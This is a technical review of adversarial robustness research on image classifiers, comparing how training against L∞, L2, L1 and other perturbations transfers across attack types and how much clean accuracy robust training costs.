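Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks at 8/255 and another against L2 attacks at 0.5. They then tested both networks with 12 kinds of attack, including these:

| Test | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 85.5% | 91.1% |
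| L∞ attack | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| L2 attack | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Color shifts | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Artificial snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Pixelation | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Smooth warping | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all 12 attacks for each picture | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Some protection carries over. The L∞-trained network does better under the L2 attack than under the L∞ attack it trained on, though this is partly because an L2 budget of 0.5 is a fairly weak attack. The L2-trained network does 11 points better than the L∞-trained one under the L2 attack. Both networks have almost no protection against smooth warping, which moves pixels slightly sideways. Warped pictures can still be classified, since another L2-trained network got 54.5% of them right after ten further passes of training on them.

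The last row matters most for security. The L∞-trained network's accuracy averages 48.7% over the 12 attacks, but it falls to 1.3% when an attacker can pick the best attack for each picture.

Rotations and shifts are a particularly clear case because they need no skill. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted it as correct only if the network got all of them right:

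| Dataset and training | Clean pictures | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Handwritten digits, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten digits, L∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |

L∞ training barely helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made models much more vulnerable to them on digits. With shifts alone, worst-case accuracy on digits was 89.8% after standard training and 34.1% after L∞ training. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with small pixel changes, the drops in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

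Training against stronger attacks of the same kind can also reduce protection against others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports tests on 100 ImageNet classes with six attacks that the networks had not been trained against: L1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG-style distortion, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. The score for each attack compares a network with others trained against that attack, so 100 means that it does about as well as they do. An ordinary network averaged 14.0. L∞ training with a budget of 4/255 raised the average to 42.3, but a budget of 32/255 raised it to only 31.8, although the score under L∞ attacks kept rising. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the larger budget and got a network less robust to the other six.

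L2 training was the better of the two, with an average of 50.7, and helped substantially against every attack except fog. The same paper tested AugMix, which trains on random blends of ordinary distortions without adversarial examples. AugMix raised one network's average from 13.2 to 23.2, a far smaller gain than adversarial training gave, but it slightly raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowered.

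The later version of this work, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024), introduced 18 new attacks that are not limited by norms. Dai and colleagues took eight of their 12 attacks from this collection. Visible attacks still get much less attention than invisible ones. *Position* (2024), which argues for defenses that can cope with new attacks, lists weather and adversarial patches as neglected cases. A patch is a small area that the attacker can repaint in any way, like a sticker on a road sign. The 5-by-5 patch in the geometry table exceeds all three budgets while covering only 2.4% of the picture.

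*Position* also notes that little theory exists to predict which unseen attacks a defense will resist. Dai and colleagues provide some by proving that the difference in a network's average loss under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the network's scores, plus a small term for sampling error. So a network is safe against a new attack if that attack can hardly move its scores. But L∞ training limits only how far L∞ changes can move the scores, and the theorem doesn't bound how far warping can move them.

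Some researchers see this as a reason to look beyond adversarial training. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, clean up each picture before it reaches the classifier. They report that robust accuracy, averaged across different norms, is 26 points higher than with adversarial training. This is promising, but such results need to be tested with attacks designed for the specific defense. PixelDefend, an earlier clean-up defense, also looked strong until Athalye and colleagues found a way around its broken gradients.

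### The 2025 fine-tuning benchmark

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch, but many developers now start from a network already pretrained on a large collection of pictures. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests whether robustness generalizes more widely in this setting. Its 1,440 configurations combine 40 pretrained networks, two losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets. All the fine-tuning used L∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests used clean pictures, L∞ attacks, L2 attacks at 2.0, L1 attacks at 75, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow.

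The best combination was a large convolutional network, pretrained on about 22,000 labeled categories and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five tests. On two of the datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best configurations had accuracies above 80% on all five tests, much better than the results on CIFAR-10 would suggest. These results required 50 passes through the data during fine-tuning. With five passes, the highest average was 26%.

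Networks that ranked high on one test also tended to rank high on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. Clean accuracy was most closely related to accuracy on common corruptions and least closely to accuracy under L1 attacks.

These correlations measure how consistently the networks rank across tests, not how well they are protected. If every network lost 40 points when the attack changed, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Two of the five tests, clean pictures and the L∞ attack, were also familiar from training. None of the tests let an attacker search for the worst rotation, warp or patch, which is where L∞ training fails most badly. The benchmark shows that a good pretrained network and enough fine-tuning can extend robustness across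 norms and common corruptions, but it gives no reason to expect the same for other attacks.

### Why researchers keep to narrow threat models

One reason to keep training against a single norm, despite the narrow protection, is that a computer can search a norm budget quickly for harmful changes. Adversarial training needs this speed because it has to find a harmful change for every picture at every update. PGD reliably finds changes with high loss within these budgets.

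Gradient search works badly on rotations and shifts, even though an angle and two distances fully describe each change. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 gradient steps against a standard CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was still 62.7%. Trying ten random transformations cut it to 20.1%, and a full search of 775 combinations cut it to 2.8%. The loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so gradient steps get stuck on low peaks. A full search at every update could make training hundreds of times slower, so Engstrom and colleagues instead trained on the worst of ten random transformations. This took about six times as long as standard training and raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 69.2%. Training can therefore cover a different set of changes if someone finds a fast enough way to search it, but training one network on several such sets at once is a separate problem.

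The other reason is that researchers need a common test. A shared perturbation budget lets them compare hundreds of defenses and try to disprove each other's claims, while "robust to anything a person would not notice" is impossible to check. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* similarly argues that its artificial corruptions make experiments systematic and repeatable, even though they differ from real conditions. The drawback is that researchers then improve what the test measures, as the rising L∞ scores on ImageNet illustrate.

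### The objection that real attackers keep to no norm

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made the best-known case against this habit. It argued that papers on defenses had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce FGSM, was a co-author.

Their main example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers know the stream is pirated, so the changes don't have to be subtle. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, as real pirates do. A detector that resists changes of 8/255 per pixel value may offer no protection against these changes.

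Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to do:

- Some must start from a given picture and make a change that no person could detect.
- Some must start from a given picture but may change it visibly, provided that the content survives, like the pirate.
- Some may submit anything that looks genuine, such as a face in a convincing disguise.
- Some may submit anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat, or malware that still works.
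- Some may submit anything at all.

A small norm budget roughly describes only attackers whose changes must be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example where those rules apply. They also wanted papers to state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must choose their attack before the defender trains, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Most research assumes the defender moves first, so the defense has to withstand any attack devised later.

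Defenders of norm budgets can reply that the budgets set a minimum standard. Engstrom and colleagues point out that two pictures close enough in norm look alike, although pictures that look alike need not be close in norm. A network that changes its answer within a small budget is therefore making a real mistake and is not robust in any broader sense. Norm budgets also help researchers study how networks represent pictures and why they fail. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted work with aims like these from their criticism.

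The reply supports using norm budgets as a research tool, but it doesn't support the security claims. Passing a minimum standard is of little use if the attacker can switch methods, and the cross-tests show how easy that can be. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network of Dai and colleagues kept 51% accuracy under the attack it had trained on but only 6% under smooth warping. Engstrom and colleagues tested a different L∞-trained network, which kept 6% under the search over rotations and shifts. A developer who wants security has to start by analyzing what an actual attacker could do to the picture, and a high score at 8/255 can't replace that analysis.

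## Can one model be trained to resist many kinds of attack?

Training on several attacks at once gives a model some protection against attackers who switch methods. A network trained against attacks in the three usual norms can resist the worst of them almost as well as a network trained only on the hardest norm resists attacks in that norm, though it loses a few points of clean accuracy. It also does better against attacks left out of its training, but its accuracy under the worst of those is still very low.

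### Average or worst case

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out two basic strategies. In both, the computer runs every attack on every training picture. The "avg" strategy trains on all the altered pictures and minimizes their average loss. The "max" strategy trains only on whichever altered version has the highest loss:

minimize over θ: E [ max over i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

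Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets of changes that the different attacks allow. With three attacks, either strategy takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

Union accuracy measures a model's resistance to several attacks together. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of the attacks, so it can't exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Not all papers use the term this way. *Generalist++* (2025) averages the accuracies under two norms and calls the result union robustness.

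### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no training method can produce a classifier that resists two attacks at once. In their example the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- x₀ is a strong feature. It equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

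Suppose d is 400, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95, so η is 0.1. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But when the label is +1, the sum of all 400 weak features has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

The attacker now has either an L∞ budget of 2η, which is 0.2 here, or an L1 budget of 2. A classifier that uses only x₀ keeps its 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1, but the L1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip x₀ every time. A classifier that adds up the weak features is vulnerable to the L∞ attack instead, which moves the sum by 400 × 0.2, or 80, and lowers accuracy to 2.3%. The L1 attack moves the sum by only 2 and leaves accuracy at 97.1%.

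One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature. The proof rules this out:

1. Take an input with the label +1 and subtract 2η from every weak feature, which the L∞ budget allows. The strong feature still follows the pattern for +1, but the weak features now follow the pattern for −1.
2. Take an input with the label −1 and flip x₀, which the L1 budget allows. The strong feature now follows the pattern for +1, and the weak features still follow the pattern for −1.
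3. The two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but different correct labels. However often a classifier is right about one, it is wrong about the other equally often.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is 50%, no better than always answering +1.

A similar theorem covers L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. For shifts of up to three pixels and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh found one classifier with an error below 10% under the L∞ attack and another that did as well under the shifts. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

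The proof shows that a conflict can exist, but it may not occur with photographs. Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are far simpler than real pictures. With other perturbation budgets, a classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks on the same data.

### The conflict on real pictures

On CIFAR-10, the conflict was mild. Tramèr and Boneh used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. Their specialists kept 71.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 66.2% under the L1 attack, so without any conflict, a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%, while the L∞ specialist reached only 16.4%. The max and avg networks both had perfect accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones.

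On handwritten digits, which were harder, a network trained on all three norms kept only about half its accuracy, partly because it had learned to mask its gradient. Its first layer contained filters that do not respond to pixel values below 0.3, the L∞ budget. Most of the background in these pictures has the value 0, so an L∞ attacker cannot activate the filters there. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a pixel past 0.3, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Attacks that use no gradients still found the harmful changes. Adversarial training usually leaves the attacker with accurate gradients, but here training on PGD had produced gradients that made PGD fail.

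### Three later methods

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks search too narrowly, because each one ignores the changes that the others allow. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) merges them into one version of PGD:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered picture.
2. Make three candidate steps. The L∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient itself, and the L1 step moves only the values with the largest gradients.
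3. Project each candidate into its own budget.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat.

MSD computes all three candidates from one gradient, so training takes about twice as long as with a single norm. In its developers' own CIFAR-10 test, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, against 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. They also found avg and max difficult to tune. On handwritten digits, max exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the settings they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs.

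Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, dropped the L2 attack from training. Their argument starts with a linear classifier that resists both an L∞ change a and an L1 change b. Any blend t·a + (1 − t)·b moves the classifier's score by a weighted average of the amounts that a and b move it, so the blend doesn't change the classification either. These blends include every L2 change up to a length of about √(ε₁ · ε∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, that is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is more than the L2 budget of 0.5. The L∞ and L1 changes alone cover L2 changes only up to 0.22.

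Networks are not linear, so this is only a rule of thumb. But when Croce and Hein varied the two budgets while keeping their product constant, resistance to L2 attacks hardly changed.

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) runs one attack per batch, so it takes no more computation than single-norm training. It uses the L1 attack with probability err₁ / (err₁ + err∞) and the L∞ attack otherwise, where err₁ and err∞ are the network's recent error rates under each attack. The attack that causes more errors is therefore used more often.

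E-AT can also fine-tune a network that already resists attacks in one norm so that it resists attacks in several. Three passes through CIFAR-10 raised the union accuracy of a large L∞-trained network from 8.1% to 51.2%, though its accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. One pass through ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 0% to 21.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

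That loss of L∞ robustness was the starting point for Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*. Their loss for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets is:

L_max + λ · KL( p∞ ‖ p₁ )

L_max is the cross-entropy loss on the worse of the L∞ and L1 adversarial examples. The other term applies only to pictures that the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. It compares the network's probabilities for the two examples, p∞ and p₁, and pulls the prediction under the L1 attack toward the correct prediction under the L∞ attack.

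When training from scratch, RAMP also uses standard training. In each pass, one copy of the network trains on clean pictures and another on adversarial examples, producing two sets of weight changes, gₙ and gₐ. For each layer, RAMP computes the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is positive, it multiplies gₙ by the cosine, and otherwise it discards gₙ. It then adds half of the scaled gₙ, if any, and half of gₐ to the old weights.

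The fairest comparison uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the usual budgets. Croce and Hein produced all of these figures except the last row, which comes from Jiang and Singh:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
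| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP (λ = 5) | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

The max strategy, the simplest way to target the worst case, is nearly as good as anything that followed. MSD no longer has the large lead over max reported in the original paper, and RAMP's lead of 0.6 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. With λ = 2, RAMP matches max's union accuracy and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. E-AT may be the more useful advance, because it uses about a third of max's computation and loses less than two points of union accuracy.

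The table also shows that the max network is less accurate under each norm than that norm's specialist, by 2.4 points under L∞, 2.7 under L2 and 10.9 under L1. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below that of the L∞ specialist and 8.5 below that of the L2 specialist. But its union accuracy is twice that of the best specialist, and about four points below 48.1%, the L∞ specialist's accuracy under its own attack, which is roughly the most one could expect from a single network of this design.

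These rankings depend on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget to 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that E-AT's geometry covers, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, against 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer, RAMP's union accuracy was 29.1%, against 23.4% for E-AT, although its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports still higher union accuracy at two other sets of budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) nevertheless describes progress on diverse attacks as limited.

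### Attacks left out of training

Training on several norms also helps somewhat against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on eight such attacks, including patches, altered picture frames, fog and warping. Accuracy under the worst of the eight was 2.0% for a network trained on L∞ alone, 15.3% for one trained with max and 15.9% for one trained with E-AT.

An attacker can also combine attacks that the network was trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between a rotation or shift and an L∞ change. This cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on their max-trained CIFAR-10 network and from 83.8% to 62.6% on their digit network. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, as one would expect if the network is nearly linear near each picture.

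Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover all changes that a person would not notice. They measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network processes two pictures:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of rescaled outputs from the network's internal layers. In a survey, this distance agreed well with people's judgments of how visible different attacks were. Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max objective but lets the attacker make any change with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. There is no simple way to project onto this set, so the attack instead maximizes the loss minus a penalty of λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), which applies only when the distance exceeds ε.

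On 100 ImageNet classes, the perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy under the worst of five attacks (L∞, L2, warping, recoloring and JPEG-style distortion), compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. It had not trained directly on any of the five, but *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the LPIPS set already contains a large part of them. On Croce and Hein's eight attacks, several of which are plainly visible, a perceptually trained network kept 8.0% accuracy, half as much as E-AT, though the two networks had different designs.

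Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal made the network less sensitive to changes in general. They defined the variation of a network over a set of changes S as

V(h, S) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

where h gives the features that the network passes to its final layer. Suppose the attacker's set T contains the training set of changes S. They proved that the average loss under T exceeds the loss under S by at most a constant times V(h, T). Since the trainer doesn't know T, their method adds λ · V(h, S) to the training loss. Low variation over S guarantees low variation over T only under a further assumption that links the two.

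In 2025, Dai and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 12 attacks. Variation regularization raised the L∞-trained network's accuracy under the worst of them from 1.3% to 5.1%. It left accuracy under L∞ attacks intact but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 82.6%. Penalizing how much random noise changes the scores raised accuracy under the worst attack the most, to 8.4%, but lowered accuracy to 40.6% under L∞ attacks and to 78.0% on clean pictures. The same penalty raised accuracy under smooth warping from 6.3% to 42.3%, so a network can improve greatly against one unseen attack and still have very weak protection overall.

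### Adding attacks after deployment

A defender may not have to foresee every attack if a deployed network can learn new ones quickly. Dai and colleagues turned this into a formal goal. For a grace period after someone discovers a new attack, the network's loss under the worst known attack may rise to a loose limit, after which it must return below a strict one. Their method, continual robust training, has three parts:

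1. Train the network on one known attack, with a penalty on sensitivity, and deploy it.
2. When a new attack appears, fine-tune for ten passes through the data. Use one known attack per batch and choose those with high error rates more often, as in E-AT.
3. Keep the penalty during fine-tuning.

The penalty is the largest Euclidean distance that the attack can move an image's class scores, averaged over the training images. It resembles the second term of TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of scores.

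The reason for the penalty is Dai and colleagues' theorem about a network's average losses under two attacks, here L₁ and L₂. The exact bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − ρ, is:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average(D₁ + D₂) + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

D₁ and D₂ are the farthest each attack can move a picture's scores, M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, M₂ is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of pictures. If losses range from 0 to 1, the last term is only about 0.014 for 10,000 pictures at 95% confidence. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one doesn't require one attack's set to contain the other's.

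In the main CIFAR-10 test, the defender started with an L2 attack and then learned of warping, L∞ and recoloring attacks in turn:

| Attacks used so far | Clean | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Recoloring | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| L2, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Then warping | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
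| Then L∞ | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Then recoloring | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Most of the improvement came before the network was trained on any new attack. The penalty alone raised accuracy under the worst of the four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%, and three rounds of fine-tuning added less than four points. The first round made the network easier to fool overall, because training it to resist warping cut its accuracy by more than half under L∞ attacks, which the defender did not yet know about.

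The penalty also helped the model stay resistant to earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on warping alone, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it.

Training from scratch on all four attacks with the max strategy gave a union accuracy of 37.4%, 2.5 points higher than the continual method, but clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. It took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole continual sequence. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13 hours and gave a union accuracy of 30.8%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than the continual method. The continual method's main advantage is therefore that a defender can patch a deployed network in about three hours.

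Adding an attack to training can also make a model less robust to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned networks on some of 21 attacks and measured how accuracy changed under the others. Training on norm attacks helped against most attacks that mimic weather and other natural distortions, but training on those usually reduced robustness to norm attacks. The net change across all pairs of training and test attacks was negative. Real conditions may differ further from any list of attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions only weakly predicts robustness to natural changes in images.

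## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost?

At the usual L∞ budgets, an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is about eight percentage points lower than that of a standard network of the same design, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 the loss is probably about 14 points. The gap is wider when the comparison is with the best standard network of any design, and is almost 30 points on CIFAR-100. The loss also depends on the perturbation budget, the kind of image and when training stops.

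### Choosing the baseline

A paper on a new defense usually gives the clean and robust accuracy of the defended network and compares both with earlier defenses. A clean accuracy of 84% might then represent a loss of two points or of ten, and a company that is thinking of using the network cannot tell which. In *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. For each one, he subtracted the accuracy of a standard model from the robust model's clean accuracy. He used several baselines, including these:

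- the best standard model on the dataset's public leaderboard;
- the median standard model on that leaderboard;
- the best standard model available in the year when the robust model came out;
- a standard model with the same architecture, or with a similar one if nobody has published a figure for an exact match.

For someone who would otherwise deploy the most accurate classifier available, that classifier is the natural baseline. It is a poor guide to the effect of adversarial training itself, because it may also have a better design or far more training data than the robust model. Isolating that effect requires a standard model with the same architecture as the robust one.

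The choice can change the answer completely. The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 78.8%. That is 12.2 points below the best standard model but only 3.8 below the median one. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Best model | Median model | Best of same year | Same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
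| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The median is an unreliable baseline because it depends on who submitted results. The 105 standard models on the ImageNet leaderboard range in accuracy from 38.1% to 91.0%, so the best and the median are far apart. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries each.

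The same-year figures show that robust models are less accurate even than the best standard models available when they were published. Those standard models appeared in 2019 and 2020 for the CIFAR datasets and in 2022 for ImageNet, so for most robust models, the best standard model at the time is still the best today.

With the architecture held fixed, about two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 gap under L∞ remains, and about half of the ImageNet gap. This is still not a controlled experiment. More than a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group used extra training data, which may hide part of the cost. The standard accuracies come from published papers and public model collections, each with its own training recipe. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* uses a public library's original weights even when newer weights from an improved recipe exist, which makes the cost look smaller for those models.

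### How good are the architecture matches?

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are approximate, all of them on the CIFAR datasets. For example, many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, which is 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for it and substituted WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. *VanillaBench* places the most robust model, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its match. The match must therefore have an accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8. The similar WideResNet-28-10 is listed at only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would put the robust model 5.6 points behind. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches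 is a safer estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched standard models on clean accuracy, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. Bunzel also mentions a third, which was ahead by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 under L2. The two CIFAR-10 cases are unconvincing because they rely on approximate matches. Every exactly matched robust model on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.84 points less accurate than its standard counterpart. The ImageNet match is exact, but its standard model was trained with the older recipe.

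The comparison also includes no robust models from after 2024, and several of its figure captions contradict its tables. One caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5% for the same group. The 64% figure is probably robust accuracy mislabeled as clean accuracy. The averages in the tables agree with one another, so they are better to cite than the captions.

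### The most robust models lose less

One might expect the most robust models to have given up the most clean accuracy. On the leaderboard it is the other way round. These are the averages for the ten models with the highest robust accuracy in each group, with a median that leaves out standard models trained on extra data:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Gap to best model | Gap to median model |
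|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | −5.9 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 93.8% | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 74.9% | −21.2 | −15.1 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 77.9% | −13.1 | −4.6 |

On CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, the ten most robust models trail the best standard model in clean accuracy by half as much as the average robust model does. These tend to be recent models with larger networks and more training data, which raise both clean and robust accuracy. A leaderboard therefore can't show how training a given network to resist stronger attacks affects its clean accuracy. Measuring that requires keeping the network and the rest of the training recipe the same.

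### How the cost grows with the budget

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* provides this experiment. Hou and Liu trained the same ResNet-18 design with five L∞ budgets on three datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The first three columns of results show clean accuracy, and the last shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

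| Training budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.1% | 75.4% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 69.8% | 60.2% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 61.1% | 55.4% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 51.5% | 43.1% |

Each increase in the size of the training perturbation lowers clean accuracy and adds less protection than the one before. On CIFAR-10, training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises accuracy under the 8/255 attack from zero to 20.5%. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises accuracy under the same attack by only 6.5 points.

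Training against a stronger attack than the model is expected to face can lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. Against an attacker limited to 4/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 had an accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 65.5% for the one trained at 4/255, but its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower.

A loss in points can also understate what users would notice. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network loses 11 points, so it mislabels 15.9% of ordinary pictures instead of 4.9%, more than three times as many. The CIFAR-100 network loses nearly 20 points, but because it already made many mistakes, it now makes only 1.8 times as many.

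### Does the number of classes matter?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but a tenth as many classes. In Hou and Liu's experiment, ResNet-18 lost 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, lost 9.0 and 18.1. The exact matches in *VanillaBench* also show a larger loss on CIFAR-100, 14.0 points compared with 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

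The loss in clean accuracy doesn't consistently rise with the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but the two networks lost only 8.9 and 10.0 points on it. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, also shows a smaller average loss than CIFAR-100, though its usual perturbation budget is half as large. The datasets also differ in image size, amount of training data and how similar their classes look, and these comparisons cannot separate those effects.

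### Accuracy and robustness during fine-tuning

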